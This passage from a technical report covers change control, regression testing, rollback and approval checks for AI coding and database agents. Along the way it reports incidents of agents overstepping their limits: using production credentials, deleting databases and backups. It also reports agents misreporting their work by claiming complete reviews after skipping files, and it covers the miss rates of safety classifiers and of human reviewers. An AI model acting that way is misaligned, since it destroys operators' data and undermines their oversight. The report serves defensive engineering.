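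The model behind an API alias can change often. The alias `deepseek-chat` has been available since May 2024, and DeepSeek documented ten releases under it in nineteen months. DeepSeek listed these updates in its release notes, but customers who used the alias received each new model without changing anything. Such a switch can matter a good deal. Kaplan cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through a similar alias, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

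Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. An engineer who notes the hash can later check that the deployment is bit-for-bit the one they tested. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing equivalent at the other six hosting companies or the nine providers. The hash covers only the files, so answers can still vary because rounding during computation changes with server load.

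The record should also name the host, because the same model can differ between hosts. Together AI discloses that it serves OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in MXFP4, a compact number format, while Groq doesn't disclose the precision it uses. By default, Microsoft's Azure adds content filters that OpenAI's own service doesn't have.

The last row of the table contains a zero because OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5 doesn't say which snapshot the company evaluated. The report refers to `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`, but customers call names such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. Even if the report named the snapshot, customers would have to trust the provider that they were getting it, because the provider also supplies the model name in each reply. An operator therefore can't assume that published safety results describe the pinned model, and has to test it.

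One person scored all the providers in this study, and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported the scores. Nobody else scored the providers independently, so it is unknown how often two raters would agree. The number of providers that document behaviour changes in existing versions is four in the text but three in the score beside it. The zero is probably more reliable than the counts in the middle of the table, because Abraham and Bucknall searched specifically for counterexamples. They measured only what providers publish, so a low score doesn't show that a provider changes its models in secret.

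### Whether a pinned model stays the same

In a review of providers' documentation, Facchini found that only Anthropic promises without reservation that a pinned model name will keep referring to the same model. That promise does not cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. OpenAI says it changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year, and that this can change a model's output.

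Huang put moral dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June 2026 and again in August, under the same fixed model name, and compared 768 matched trials.

- With reasoning effort set to low, the model had reasoned before 59% of its answers in June. In August it never did.
- With reasoning off, a bias towards one printed position among the answer options fell by about half, from −0.176 to −0.091 on a scale from −1 to 1.
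- A second bias, measured by asking whether the model approved of an action and then whether it opposed it, was −0.273 both times.
- The model began to refuse two dilemmas about veterinary care that it had answered before.

Huang attributes the difference to the passage of time rather than to the prompts. The client's wrapping text was the same in both months except for the date and version stamps, which leave a small gap in the argument because the model could read them. Anthropic says it doesn't change the weights behind an existing model name, but that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change, causing "minor differences". Huang couldn't tell which of these had changed, if any, and found no notice of a change from Anthropic. The fall in position bias is also imprecise because it is based on 11 matched groups of trials, though two larger comparisons found falls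 of 41% to 48%.

This is good evidence that a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same, and it agrees with Facchini's finding that a dated GPT-4.1 snapshot made different investment decisions a year later. Neither study tested tool calls, but an agent that stops reasoning before it acts could plausibly handle a rejected login differently, and its settings would still show "low". The version record therefore includes the number of reasoning tokens the model actually used, where a fall from 310 to zero would be easy to notice.

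A third case is more dramatic but harder to interpret. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used a dated GPT-4o snapshot as an evaluator in an experiment on agents that adapt themselves. The main measure of the evaluator's influence averaged 1.18 across eight runs in May 2026 but was exactly zero in each of eight identical runs in June. The difference is far too large to be chance. The researchers say they verified the protocol and the model name, and they call a silent update the only plausible explanation. However, a fault in the experiment's software could also produce eight exact zeros.

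### Regression tests and compatibility gates

Regression testing means running the same tests on the old and new versions to find anything that has stopped working. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, recommend doing this after every change to the code, prompt or model, and checking the agent's steps as well as its result.

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes a three-part procedure for testing an update. A *production contract* states what the system must do, with a measurable threshold for each requirement. A test suite groups the tests by risk, so that a good score in one group can't hide a bad score in another. A *compatibility gate* compares each group's score with its threshold and, if any group falls short, blocks the update until someone has reviewed it. The paper's example is a coding assistant that must pass over 95% of its database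 tests, produce valid JSON every time and commit no security violations.

A contract for the duplicate-rows agent could have three requirements:

1. In an ordinary cleanup, the 400 duplicates are gone and nothing else has changed, in at least 85 of 100 runs.
2. When the staging server rejects a login, the agent uses no other credential in any of 300 runs.
3. When the request doesn't say which database it means, the agent asks before acting in at least 95 of 100 runs.

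These numbers are hard to choose well. A version that succeeds at 90% of ordinary cleanups would still miss the first threshold about 4% of the time by chance. The March version of the agent, which used the production credential in 1 run out of 100, would almost certainly fail the second. The engineer would learn that the version already in use isn't fit to run with access to that credential.

Chishti and colleagues tested their procedure on seven Claude models with 25 programming prompts, running each prompt three to five times by hand. Functions for SQL and authentication stayed stable across models, while structured output varied more. For example, one model wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and another wrapped its output in extra metadata. They report that a SQL function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one test the next, which they take as a sign of a silent infrastructure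 change. With so few runs, ordinary non-determinism explains it equally well. They acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by intuition and could not tell how much of the relevant behaviour their prompts covered.

Testing before an update can only stop updates that the operator is able to refuse. If the provider changes something behind a pinned version name, the change reaches production untested. Running the same tests on a schedule, perhaps every week, will at least reveal it afterwards.

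### When the average hides a change

An update can leave an agent's overall score unchanged and still make the agent more dangerous. Suppose a test suite has 200 requests. In 160 of them the agent should simply act, and its only mistakes are needless questions. The other 40 are risky, so the agent should ask first, and its only mistakes are actions without approval. The results (invented) are:

| | Old version | New version |
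| --- | --- | --- |
| Routine requests handled correctly | 144 of 160 | 156 of 160 |
| Risky requests handled correctly | 36 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| All requests | 180 of 200 (90%) | 180 of 200 (90%) |

The new version asks for approval less often, regardless of a request's risk. It asks the engineer 12 fewer unnecessary questions but takes 12 more risky actions without approval, and these changes carry equal weight in the average. A gate with a separate threshold for risky requests would block the update, because the agent now handles only 60% of them correctly.

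Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a statistic that makes this sort of change visible:

D = Pr[g(x) ≠ g′(x)]

Here g(x) is the type of outcome the old version produces for request x, such as answering, asking a person or acting, and g′(x) is the type the new version produces. If the only changes in the example are from asking to acting, 24 of the 200 requests have a different outcome and D is 12%. The engineer should then look at which requests have a different outcome and in which direction each changed. All 12 risky requests whose outcome changed went from "ask" to "act". If changes in either direction were equally likely, all 12 would change in the same direction only about once in 2,000 times.

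D has two limitations. Abbas and colleagues mention one, that it misses a change in an answer's content if the type stays the same. For example, an agent that deletes the wrong 400 rows still counts as acting. So does one that drops and reloads the table, unless the engineer makes structural changes a separate type.

Non-determinism causes the other problem. *RADE* is a conceptual paper without an experiment, and its formula treats each version as giving one outcome per request. With the six-rule policy from the previous section, the March agent finishes in 90 runs out of 100, waits for approval in 9 and meets a refusal in 1. Two runs of this same version have different outcomes with probability:

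1 − (0.90² + 0.09² + 0.01²) = 18%

D would therefore be 18% even if nothing had changed. Two runs of the June agent, with counts of 60, 37 and 3, differ 50% of the time. A March run and a June run differ 43% of the time. An engineer who compared 43% with 50% might conclude that the agent hadn't changed.

Subtracting the average of the two self-comparisons, 34%, leaves about 8 percentage points. This remainder is half the sum of the squared differences between the two versions' rates, so it is zero only if every rate is the same in both versions. Estimating it requires several runs of each request on each version.

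### Shadow runs and canary releases

A test suite covers only the situations that someone thought of. Web service engineers have two ways to try a new version on real requests, and both need some care with an agent that can change data.

In a *shadow run*, the new version receives a copy of each real request, but the harness records its commands instead of executing them. This is harder for an agent than for a program that answers each request once, because an agent needs the result of one command before it can choose the next. If the old version has already deleted the 400 duplicates, the new version will find none. To avoid this, the engineer can give the new version its own copy of the database, taken when the task began. Another method, which doesn't need a copy, is to replay the old version's recorded results until the two versions send different commands. That is often enough to show,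 for example, that one version retries the login while the other opens a configuration file.

In a *canary release*, the new version handles a small share of real tasks, and the operator increases the share if nothing goes wrong. Both versions handle the same mix of requests over the same days, so changes in the database or the workload don't distort the comparison, but the new version's mistakes affect production.

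Suppose a company runs 500 tasks a day and gives 5% of them, or 25 a day, to the new version as a canary. If the share of runs that delete by key has fallen from 90% to 60%, the operator would probably notice within a day. If attempts to use the production credential have risen from 1% to 3%, the operator needs about 580 canary tasks to detect the rise reliably. That takes 23 days, during which the new version will make about 17 attempts. Without a policy layer to refuse and log them, each of these attempts could delete customer records.

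Canary releases are therefore a poor way to find rare, destructive problems. Rehearsals with a deliberately rejected login are safer for those.

### The case against pinning

A pinned model still varies from run to run, at least on ordinary commercial services. If an agent running the March version of a model uses the production credential once in 100 runs, pinning that version keeps the rate the same.

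Pinning also preserves defects. A newer model may be better at staying within its instructions, and a newer harness may fix a bug that causes the agent to lose them. Fixes outside the model can still reach customers who have pinned it. For example, according to Facchini, Anthropic added a new safety filter when it redeployed Claude Fable 5 on 1 July 2026 but left the weights unchanged. Such fixes are convenient, but they are also the kind of untested change that pinning was supposed to prevent.

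The most practical objection to pinning is that pins expire. This table shows the notice periods that companies stated on 29 October 2026 for generally available models, and what they did with particular models.

| Company | Stated minimum notice | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 6 months | GPT-4.1 snapshot: 3 months, ending 14 January 2027 |
| Mistral | 6 months | Mistral Large 2411: 3 months, ended 31 May 2026 |
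| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1: no retirement before 1 September 2027 |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks, or 3 days for a redirect | DeepSeek-V3.1: left the shared service on 14 May 2026 |
| Google | None | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 3.5 months, ended 1 June 2026 |

OpenAI and Mistral each gave half the notice stated in their own policies. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but it gave no reason in this case. Preview models get shorter notice, about two weeks at OpenAI and Google. Facchini found no contract that guarantees a stable model, and the companies can edit the pages that state the notice periods. A model can also become temporarily unavailable without being retired, as Anthropic's Fable models were from 12 June to 1 July 2026.

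An operator can sometimes keep using a retired model by changing hosts. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, but Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. The new host may use different filters or precision, so the move itself needs a regression test.

These objections are reasons to plan for updates, but I don't think they are reasons to use an alias. An operator who uses an alias also has to migrate, but can't choose the day. With a pin and 60 days' notice, an engineer has time to run the test suite, a week of shadow runs and a month-long canary release. Three days' notice leaves time for little more than the test suite. However long the notice, the engineer should run the full suite on the old version once more before it shuts down and keep the logs, because the old version won't be available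 for comparison afterwards.

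## Change control, staged execution and recovery

Testing a new version shows how an agent usually behaves, but someone still has to decide whether a particular change should reach a live system. Engineers used change control for this long before agents existed. One person proposes a change, others assess its impact and approve it, someone applies it at an agreed time, and the team keeps a record of the change and a way to undo it.

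### Change control before agents

NIST, the US standards institute, sets out this procedure in control CM-3 of SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. FedRAMP's *Configuration Management* reproduces the text for companies that sell cloud services to the US government. Under CM-3, an organisation has to:

1. decide which types of change need control
2. review each proposed change, including its effects on security and privacy, and approve or reject it
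3. document the decision
4. carry out the approved changes
5. keep records of them for a set period
6. monitor and review this work
7. give a named group the job of overseeing it

The group that reviews and approves proposed changes is often a change advisory board, according to NIST's discussion of configuration change control in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-3*. Related controls call for testing a change before finalising it, checking afterwards that the affected safeguards still work, and keeping earlier configurations so that the team can restore them.

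CM-3 leaves the choice in step 1 to the organisation. A company could list table structures and server settings but leave out ordinary changes to rows, and it would still comply with CM-3 if an agent deleted 400 customer records without review. An optional, stricter rule in the catalogue requires software to block every change until the approvals arrive. FedRAMP requires this only for services in Class D, which has the most requirements, and doesn't require a second person's authorisation in any class.

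The procedure depends on changes arriving slowly enough for people to read them. A company that runs 500 agent tasks a day completes 2,500 between weekly board meetings. The procedure also depends on the proposer making the change as proposed. An engineer with approval to delete 400 rows by key will normally do just that, but an agent with the same approval generates its commands again, and they may differ from the ones it proposed.

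### Approving a script instead of a request

Suppose a reviewer watches one rehearsal of the duplicate-rows task, sees the agent delete by key, and approves the request "remove the duplicate customers". With the invented figures, the chance that the real run does something the reviewer has never seen is 10% in March and 40% in June.

The reviewer can approve a file, such as a saved Terraform plan, a migration script or a list of SQL statements. The approval should include the file's hash, so that any later edit to the file invalidates the approval. Something other than the agent should apply the file, so that the agent can't apply one that nobody has read.

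A plan written in prose doesn't determine exactly what will run. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the code and writes a plan, and edits normally stay blocked until the user approves it. The session then switches to another mode and Claude starts editing, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Reviewing the plan is useful for catching a bad idea early, but the user has approved only a description, which the agent still has to turn into commands.

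The same document describes a smaller case where Claude Code does require a fixed text. Its automatic check blocks a forced recursive deletion if the target is a variable whose value came only from earlier command output, and lifts the block if the agent writes the actual path into the command. A reviewer can then see what the command will delete, which was impossible with the command that reportedly wiped the Mythic Society's archive.

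A fixed script can still do harm if the database has changed since the review, so a good script checks that the facts it depends on still hold and stops if they don't.

### The duplicate rows under change control

A staging database rarely needs this much care, but the steps would be the same for a live one.

1. The engineer makes a *branch*, an isolated copy of the staging database, and gives the agent a credential for the branch only. The agent can try several methods there. Its product is a script, and the engineer throws the branch away.
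2. A deployment program runs the script on a fresh branch and compares every table before and after. It reports 400 fewer customers, 400 new entries in the audit log and no other differences.
3. A colleague reads the script and the report, and approves the script's hash.
4. At the agreed time, the deployment program checks the hash and runs the script on staging with its own credential.
5. The program repeats the comparison from step 2 on the real database.

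The script might look like this in PostgreSQL:

```
BEGIN;
DO $$
DECLARE n integer;
BEGIN
  DELETE FROM customers AS dup
  USING customers AS orig
  WHERE dup.id BETWEEN 90001 AND 90400
    AND orig.id < 90001
    AND orig.email = dup.email;
  GET DIAGNOSTICS n = ROW_COUNT;
  IF n <> 400 THEN
    RAISE EXCEPTION 'deleted % rows, expected 400', n;
  END IF;
END $$;
COMMIT;
```

It deletes a row only if an older customer has the same email address, and it cancels everything if the number of deleted rows isn't exactly 400. If someone ran it on production by mistake, it would find few or no matches among the real customers, raise an error and leave the table unchanged.

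The agent's output varies as much as before, but the script is now fixed before the review. If the agent writes a different script tomorrow, that script would need its own approval. If the comparison in step 2 covers triggers as well as rows, it would catch a lost audit trigger, as would the exit check described earlier. The comparison would also show that a cascade rule had deleted test orders, which the row count inside the script would miss.

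Testing a script on a branch of the production database won't show whether it would make other programs wait for a lock, because no other programs are using the branch. The branch also contains real customers' details, which the agent can read unless someone masks them first.

### Undoing a change

Within a single database, a transaction makes it possible to undo changes. The database either keeps all the changes made between `BEGIN` and `COMMIT` or, if something fails, cancels them all. A transaction can't be rolled back after `COMMIT`, and some statements can't be rolled back even before it. For example, PostgreSQL can roll back a `DROP TABLE`, but MySQL commits it immediately. An open transaction can also hold locks, so a harness shouldn't keep one open while waiting for a model's output or a person's review.

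Many tasks involve several systems that don't share a transaction. An agent might create a server, register its web address and charge a customer. A *saga* pairs each step with a compensating action that is meant to cancel it. If the charge fails without taking effect, the program compensates for the earlier steps in reverse order, removing the web address and then deleting the server. Compensation doesn't restore the original state exactly. A refund leaves two entries on the customer's statement, and other people may have acted on the charge before it was refunded.

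*POLAR* (2026) reviews attempts to apply this idea to agents. One of them, SagaLLM, has a model write the compensating actions when it plans the work. This is convenient, but a model can get a compensating action wrong as easily as the action it is meant to undo, and nobody discovers the mistake until they need to recover. *POLAR* instead derives the recovery sequence from a formal description of how objects in the system are related, and shows it to the reviewer before approval. If the sequence is empty, the reviewer knows that the action can't be undone.

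*Soft deletion* makes more changes reversible. The program marks rows as deleted, or moves them to another table, and permanently deletes them only after a delay. The script above could move the 400 duplicates into a table called `removed_customers` and have a separate job delete them after 30 days. The delay has to apply to every way of deleting the data, which Railway's didn't in the PocketOS case. Soft deletion also uses more storage, and can conflict with a legal duty to erase someone's data.

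If everything else fails, the operator needs a backup that the agent's credential can't delete. PocketOS and DataTalks.Club lost backups in the same operation that deleted their databases. Engineers describe a backup by how much recent data a restore may lose (the *recovery point*) and how long the restore may take (the *recovery time*). PocketOS's own backup had a recovery point of three months. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found almost no research on rollback and none that measured recovery point or recovery time.

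A backup is only useful if someone has practised restoring it. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) makes the same point about restoring an earlier version of an agent. Restoring the old prompt may not be enough, because the old version may also need its own tool versions, settings and memory in the old format. The paper recommends identifying irreversible side effects before enabling a new version.

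### Rewinding the agent as well as the system

Many agent products let a user rewind the conversation, which removes the later turns from the prompt but does not undo changes to files or the database. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites work in which full-system checkpoints restored local files where rewinding the chat had failed. It also cites other work in which holding external actions in a buffer for checking reduced irreversible mistakes.

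The model's server can also keep traces of discarded turns, because it saves time by storing intermediate results for text it has already processed. In 25 of 63 cases audited across seven families of open-weight models, stored results from an abandoned attempt changed a later decision, even though the abandoned text was no longer in the request.

*AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and environment together and keeps a memory of earlier attempts. Without that memory, the agent may well repeat its mistakes. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to assess 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, mostly on question-answering tasks. They judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 runs, and that in 56 the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would still have had. These proportions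 may be different for database work.

### Retrying an interrupted run

Suppose an agent asks a payment service to refund a customer, and the connection drops before the reply arrives. The refund may or may not have gone through. If the agent tries again, the customer may receive the money twice.

Ordinary software prevents a retried request from taking effect twice by attaching a unique label, called an *idempotency key*. If the service receives the same label again, it returns the earlier result without repeating the action. This works only if the retry carries the same label. *ACRFence* (2026) describes an agent that returns to a checkpoint from before a bank transfer and retries it with a newly generated label, so the bank treats the retry as a new transfer. It also lists reports of repeated or misdirected side effects from 12 agent frameworks, including at least eight for LangGraph and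 five for Claude Code.

Wang, Wen and colleagues cite two benchmarks that measured how often actions are duplicated. In 56% to 74% of LIMBO episodes, frontier models duplicated a write that was still in progress or had arrived twice. Adding an idempotency key to every write reduced the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. In UndoBench, simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the effect in 53% of trials.

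The harness should therefore create the key without input from the model and save it before sending the request. A database script can get similar protection by inserting its own number into a table of applied changes, in the same transaction as the change. The table doesn't allow duplicate numbers, so a second attempt fails and changes nothing. Migration tools have long kept a similar list.

Sometimes it is best not to retry until someone has checked what already went through. After a Microsoft 365 outage in November 2026, the council in Hamilton, New Zealand, kept its online services closed over a weekend and reopened them one at a time. Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?* uses the council's example to propose that no agent should resume work after an outage until someone has found out which transactions went through and checked that old approvals still apply.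 The outage didn't involve an agent, and the article's example of a hospital ordering the same supplies twice is hypothetical.

### STRATUS, an agent that can undo its repairs

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents and tests an undo system for agents that repair cloud services. One agent detects failures and another diagnoses them, but neither can change anything. A third makes repairs, and a fourth reverses them if they don't help. Only one agent may write at a time.

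STRATUS measures how bad the current state is with a severity score:

μ = w1 × alerts + w2 × broken service guarantees + w3 × failed machines

The weights w1, w2 and w3 are positive, and a complete crash counts as infinitely severe. Each repair works like a transaction:

1. Record the current state and its score.
2. Run at most 20 commands, and put each change on a stack.
3. Calculate the score again. If it is no higher than before, keep the repair.
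4. Otherwise, take the changes off the stack in reverse order and undo each one.

In one of the paper's examples, the score is 15 when a repair begins. It rises to 22 while the service is down for an upgrade, then falls to 11, so STRATUS keeps the upgrade. If the upgrade uses a faulty software image, the score rises to 24 and then 30, so STRATUS returns the system to the state that scored 15. The score may get worse during a repair, but not from one completed repair to the next.

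This works only if every command can be undone. STRATUS rejects irreversible commands or replaces them with reversible ones. For example, instead of deleting a file, it moves the file to a backup volume.

With the model GPT-4o, the test on 13 simulated cloud failures gave these results:

| Version | Failures repaired | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One attempt only | 2 (15.4%) | 73 seconds |
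| Retry without undoing the last attempt | 3 (23.1%) | 1,222 seconds |
| Undo, then retry | 9 (69.2%) | 812 seconds |

The difference is large and plausible, since a failed repair often leaves the system harder to fix. The ability to undo therefore made the agent more useful as well as safer, though the test covered only 13 failures and used GPT-4o, an old model. On a second benchmark, STRATUS repaired 9 of 18 failures, but in eight of the problems it exploited faults that disappeared when a component restarted. Chen, Pan and colleagues say this may not work in reality.

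STRATUS would give less protection to the customer records in the running example. If an agent deleted 400 of them, the servers would stay healthy and there might be no alert, so the score wouldn't rise and STRATUS would keep the change. The design also assumes that no one else is writing to the system. Restoring a table in a live database to its state ten minutes earlier would erase every order placed since then.

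### How much checking a change needs

Mandl and colleagues propose choosing the type of check based on how easy a change is to check and whether it can be reversed. The database examples in this grid were added for this report.

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reversible | Accept automatically if the result passes. *Delete exact duplicates and keep a copy.* | Accept, then check a sample or review afterwards. *Correct misspelt addresses and keep the old ones.* |
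| Irreversible | Check strictly before the effect. *Delete backups older than a set date.* | Require human approval, or don't use a language model. *Merge customer records that look alike and discard the originals.* |

The grid is untested, like the Deterministic Envelope, but it is a sensible way to decide where to spend reviewers' time. An operator can also move a change to a different part of the grid. For example, keeping the original records for a month makes the merger reversible, so it needs only a sample check.

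Reversibility also depends on how long the reversal takes. A change that takes three days to reverse, as the PocketOS deletion did, belongs in the bottom row if its effects matter within an hour.

### Where coding tools ask for approval

Mandl and colleagues also used the vendors' documentation in October 2026 to compare where four coding tools place their checks. The table combines their comparison with details from Anthropic and OpenAI.

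| Tool | Limits on the agent's work | Who or what approves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | A check on individual actions, with a sandbox as an extra layer | A person in Manual mode, a classifier in auto mode |
| Codex | A sandbox, with a check when an action would leave it | A person, or a second agent if the user chooses Auto-review |
| Gemini CLI | An optional sandbox, and a check on each tool in folders the user hasn't marked as trusted | A person, or the chosen approval mode |
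| Copilot cloud agent | A separate branch of the code, with restricted network access | A person who reviews the finished change |

In two of these tools, an action that "requires approval" can now be approved without a person. Mandl and colleagues report that Claude Code never automatically approves certain critical deletions, such as removing the whole home directory. Anthropic confirms that no permission rule can approve them, but in auto mode the classifier can. Pro, Max and Team plans now start in auto mode, while Enterprise plans and API keys start in Manual mode.

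Codex is similar. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a tool call marked as destructive always requires approval. But OpenAI's *Auto-review* says that a second agent can decide whether to approve calls that need approval because of their markings. An operator who wants a person to approve destructive calls therefore has to check whether auto-review is on.

The Copilot arrangement is the closest to traditional change control, since a person reviews a fixed set of changes before the agent's code goes any further. But a branch isolates only the code, so if the agent's tests connect to a live database, they can change the database before the review.

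### Whether people read what they approve

Human approval protects a system only if the human notices the problem. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't show that users click carelessly, though it is often taken as evidence that they do. If 97% of the requests were harmless, a careful reviewer would approve 97% of them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reviewing agent in Codex approves 99.1% of the requests that reach it, and boredom is an unlikely explanation for that rate.

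A better measure is how many dangerous requests people catch. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with an agent, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time, and the auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The published totals are enough to work out the overlap:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
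| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding these testers as a second check after the classifier would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943. The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published this study to explain why it was making auto mode the default, and the testers worked in a test environment with nothing at stake. An engineer with a production database to protect would probably do better than 13.6%. Still, the decline over a session is hard to explain except by habit, and users' settings are consistent with that explanation. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users had allowed every command beginning with `python`,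 which can do almost anything.

Automatic reviewers make mistakes too. Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped, according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In most of these misses, it detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. OpenAI's reviewer denied 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped. Both companies warn against treating these systems as guarantees, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

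That recommendation is compatible with the experiment if people review something different. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Part of the gap may exist because a plan can be safe and still not be what the user wanted, but the gap suggests that people read plans. A script with a before-and-after comparison of the tables gives a reviewer something equally substantial to read, once per change instead of once per command.

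Drift can make habitual approval worse. Under the six-rule policy from the earlier section, 9% of the March agent's runs wait for a person. At 500 such tasks a day, that is 45 requests, which take an hour and a half to review at two minutes each. The June figures give 185 requests, which take more than six hours. Reviewers therefore have less time for each request, while the agent takes the riskier route more often.

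### What companies changed after accidents

After the AWS outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory, a remedy that depends on reviewers' attention. Replit and Anthropic chose automatic safeguards. After Lemkin's database disappeared, Replit announced that it would automatically separate development databases from production ones. Anthropic's log of incidents includes attempts to run migrations on a production database. Its auto mode now blocks production migrations and `terraform destroy` by default, though a model applies that rule.

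Separating the databases is probably the strongest of these measures against a repeat of the Replit accident, because it doesn't depend on how alert a reviewer is. Peer review can catch more kinds of problems, because a colleague may notice one that nobody wrote a rule for. But it wouldn't have helped at DataTalks.Club if the colleague had found `terraform destroy` as reasonable as Grigorev did.

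### The objection that review makes agents slow

An agent loses much of its speed advantage when it has to wait for a person. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. Each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user in manual mode. A reviewing agent handled these instead, approving 713 and denying 7. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, so it stopped to ask a person only three times. Anthropic says that auto mode users at companies that adopted it complete about 25% more code changes, although the keenest users may have been the first to switch it on.

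An operator can keep much of the agent's speed by reserving human review for irreversible changes. The agent can work without interruption on a branch, and it can start another task while a script waits for approval. The choice of agent also affects how much work people must review. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

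It is hard to know which changes are irreversible. An agent that misjudges what a command will do, as the Supabase and PocketOS agents apparently did, will also misjudge whether the command needs review. It is safer to follow STRATUS and treat every change as irreversible unless someone has tested a way to undo it. This means more reviews at first, but engineers can reduce them by adding branches, soft deletion and tested restores.

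### Records of runs that nobody can repeat

When a conventional script fails, an engineer can often run it again and watch. An agent may do something else the second time, so the record of the original run has to be good enough on its own. Mandl and colleagues define a run record as four things:

R = (state before, path taken, results of the checks, state after)

The record includes the conditions that the result had to meet and the configuration of the task. Huo and colleagues describe the agent's path in more detail, with each step listing the agent's reasoning, its proposed action, the action that took place and the result. The proposed action and the actual one need separate entries because a policy layer may have refused or altered the call.

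For the duplicate-rows change, the record might contain:

| Part | Content |
| --- | --- |
| State before | Identifier of the branch, 800 customers |
| Configuration | Model, harness, prompt and tool versions |
| Path | Every proposed call, the policy layer's verdict, and the result |
| Script | Full text and hash |
| Checks | Comparison of all tables on the fresh branch |
| Approval | Who approved which hash, and when |
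| Application | Credential, time and the database's reply |
| State after | 400 customers, audit trigger present |
| Way back | Location of the 400 removed rows, and the date of their final deletion |

An auditor can use this record to find out what changed, who approved it and on what evidence, without rerunning the agent. The record can't show why the model chose that method.

Evidence of what an agent did should come from software other than the agent where possible, such as the database's own row counts. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite a study in which coding agents skipped files they had been asked to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of the runs with skipped files, the agents claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap.

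The record also has to identify which component produced each entry. In 26 of 58 failed runs from one public collection, the model provider's content filter stopped the agent in charge, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent wrote. Human annotators had already labelled the agent they held responsible for each failure. In 21 of the 25 of these runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues could compare, the labelled agent was not the one the filter had stopped.

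An agent that can edit its own log can damage the evidence, even by accident during a cleanup. Claude Code's classifier blocks changes to session transcripts by default. A stronger safeguard is to send the log to storage where the agent's credentials let it add entries but not alter or delete them.
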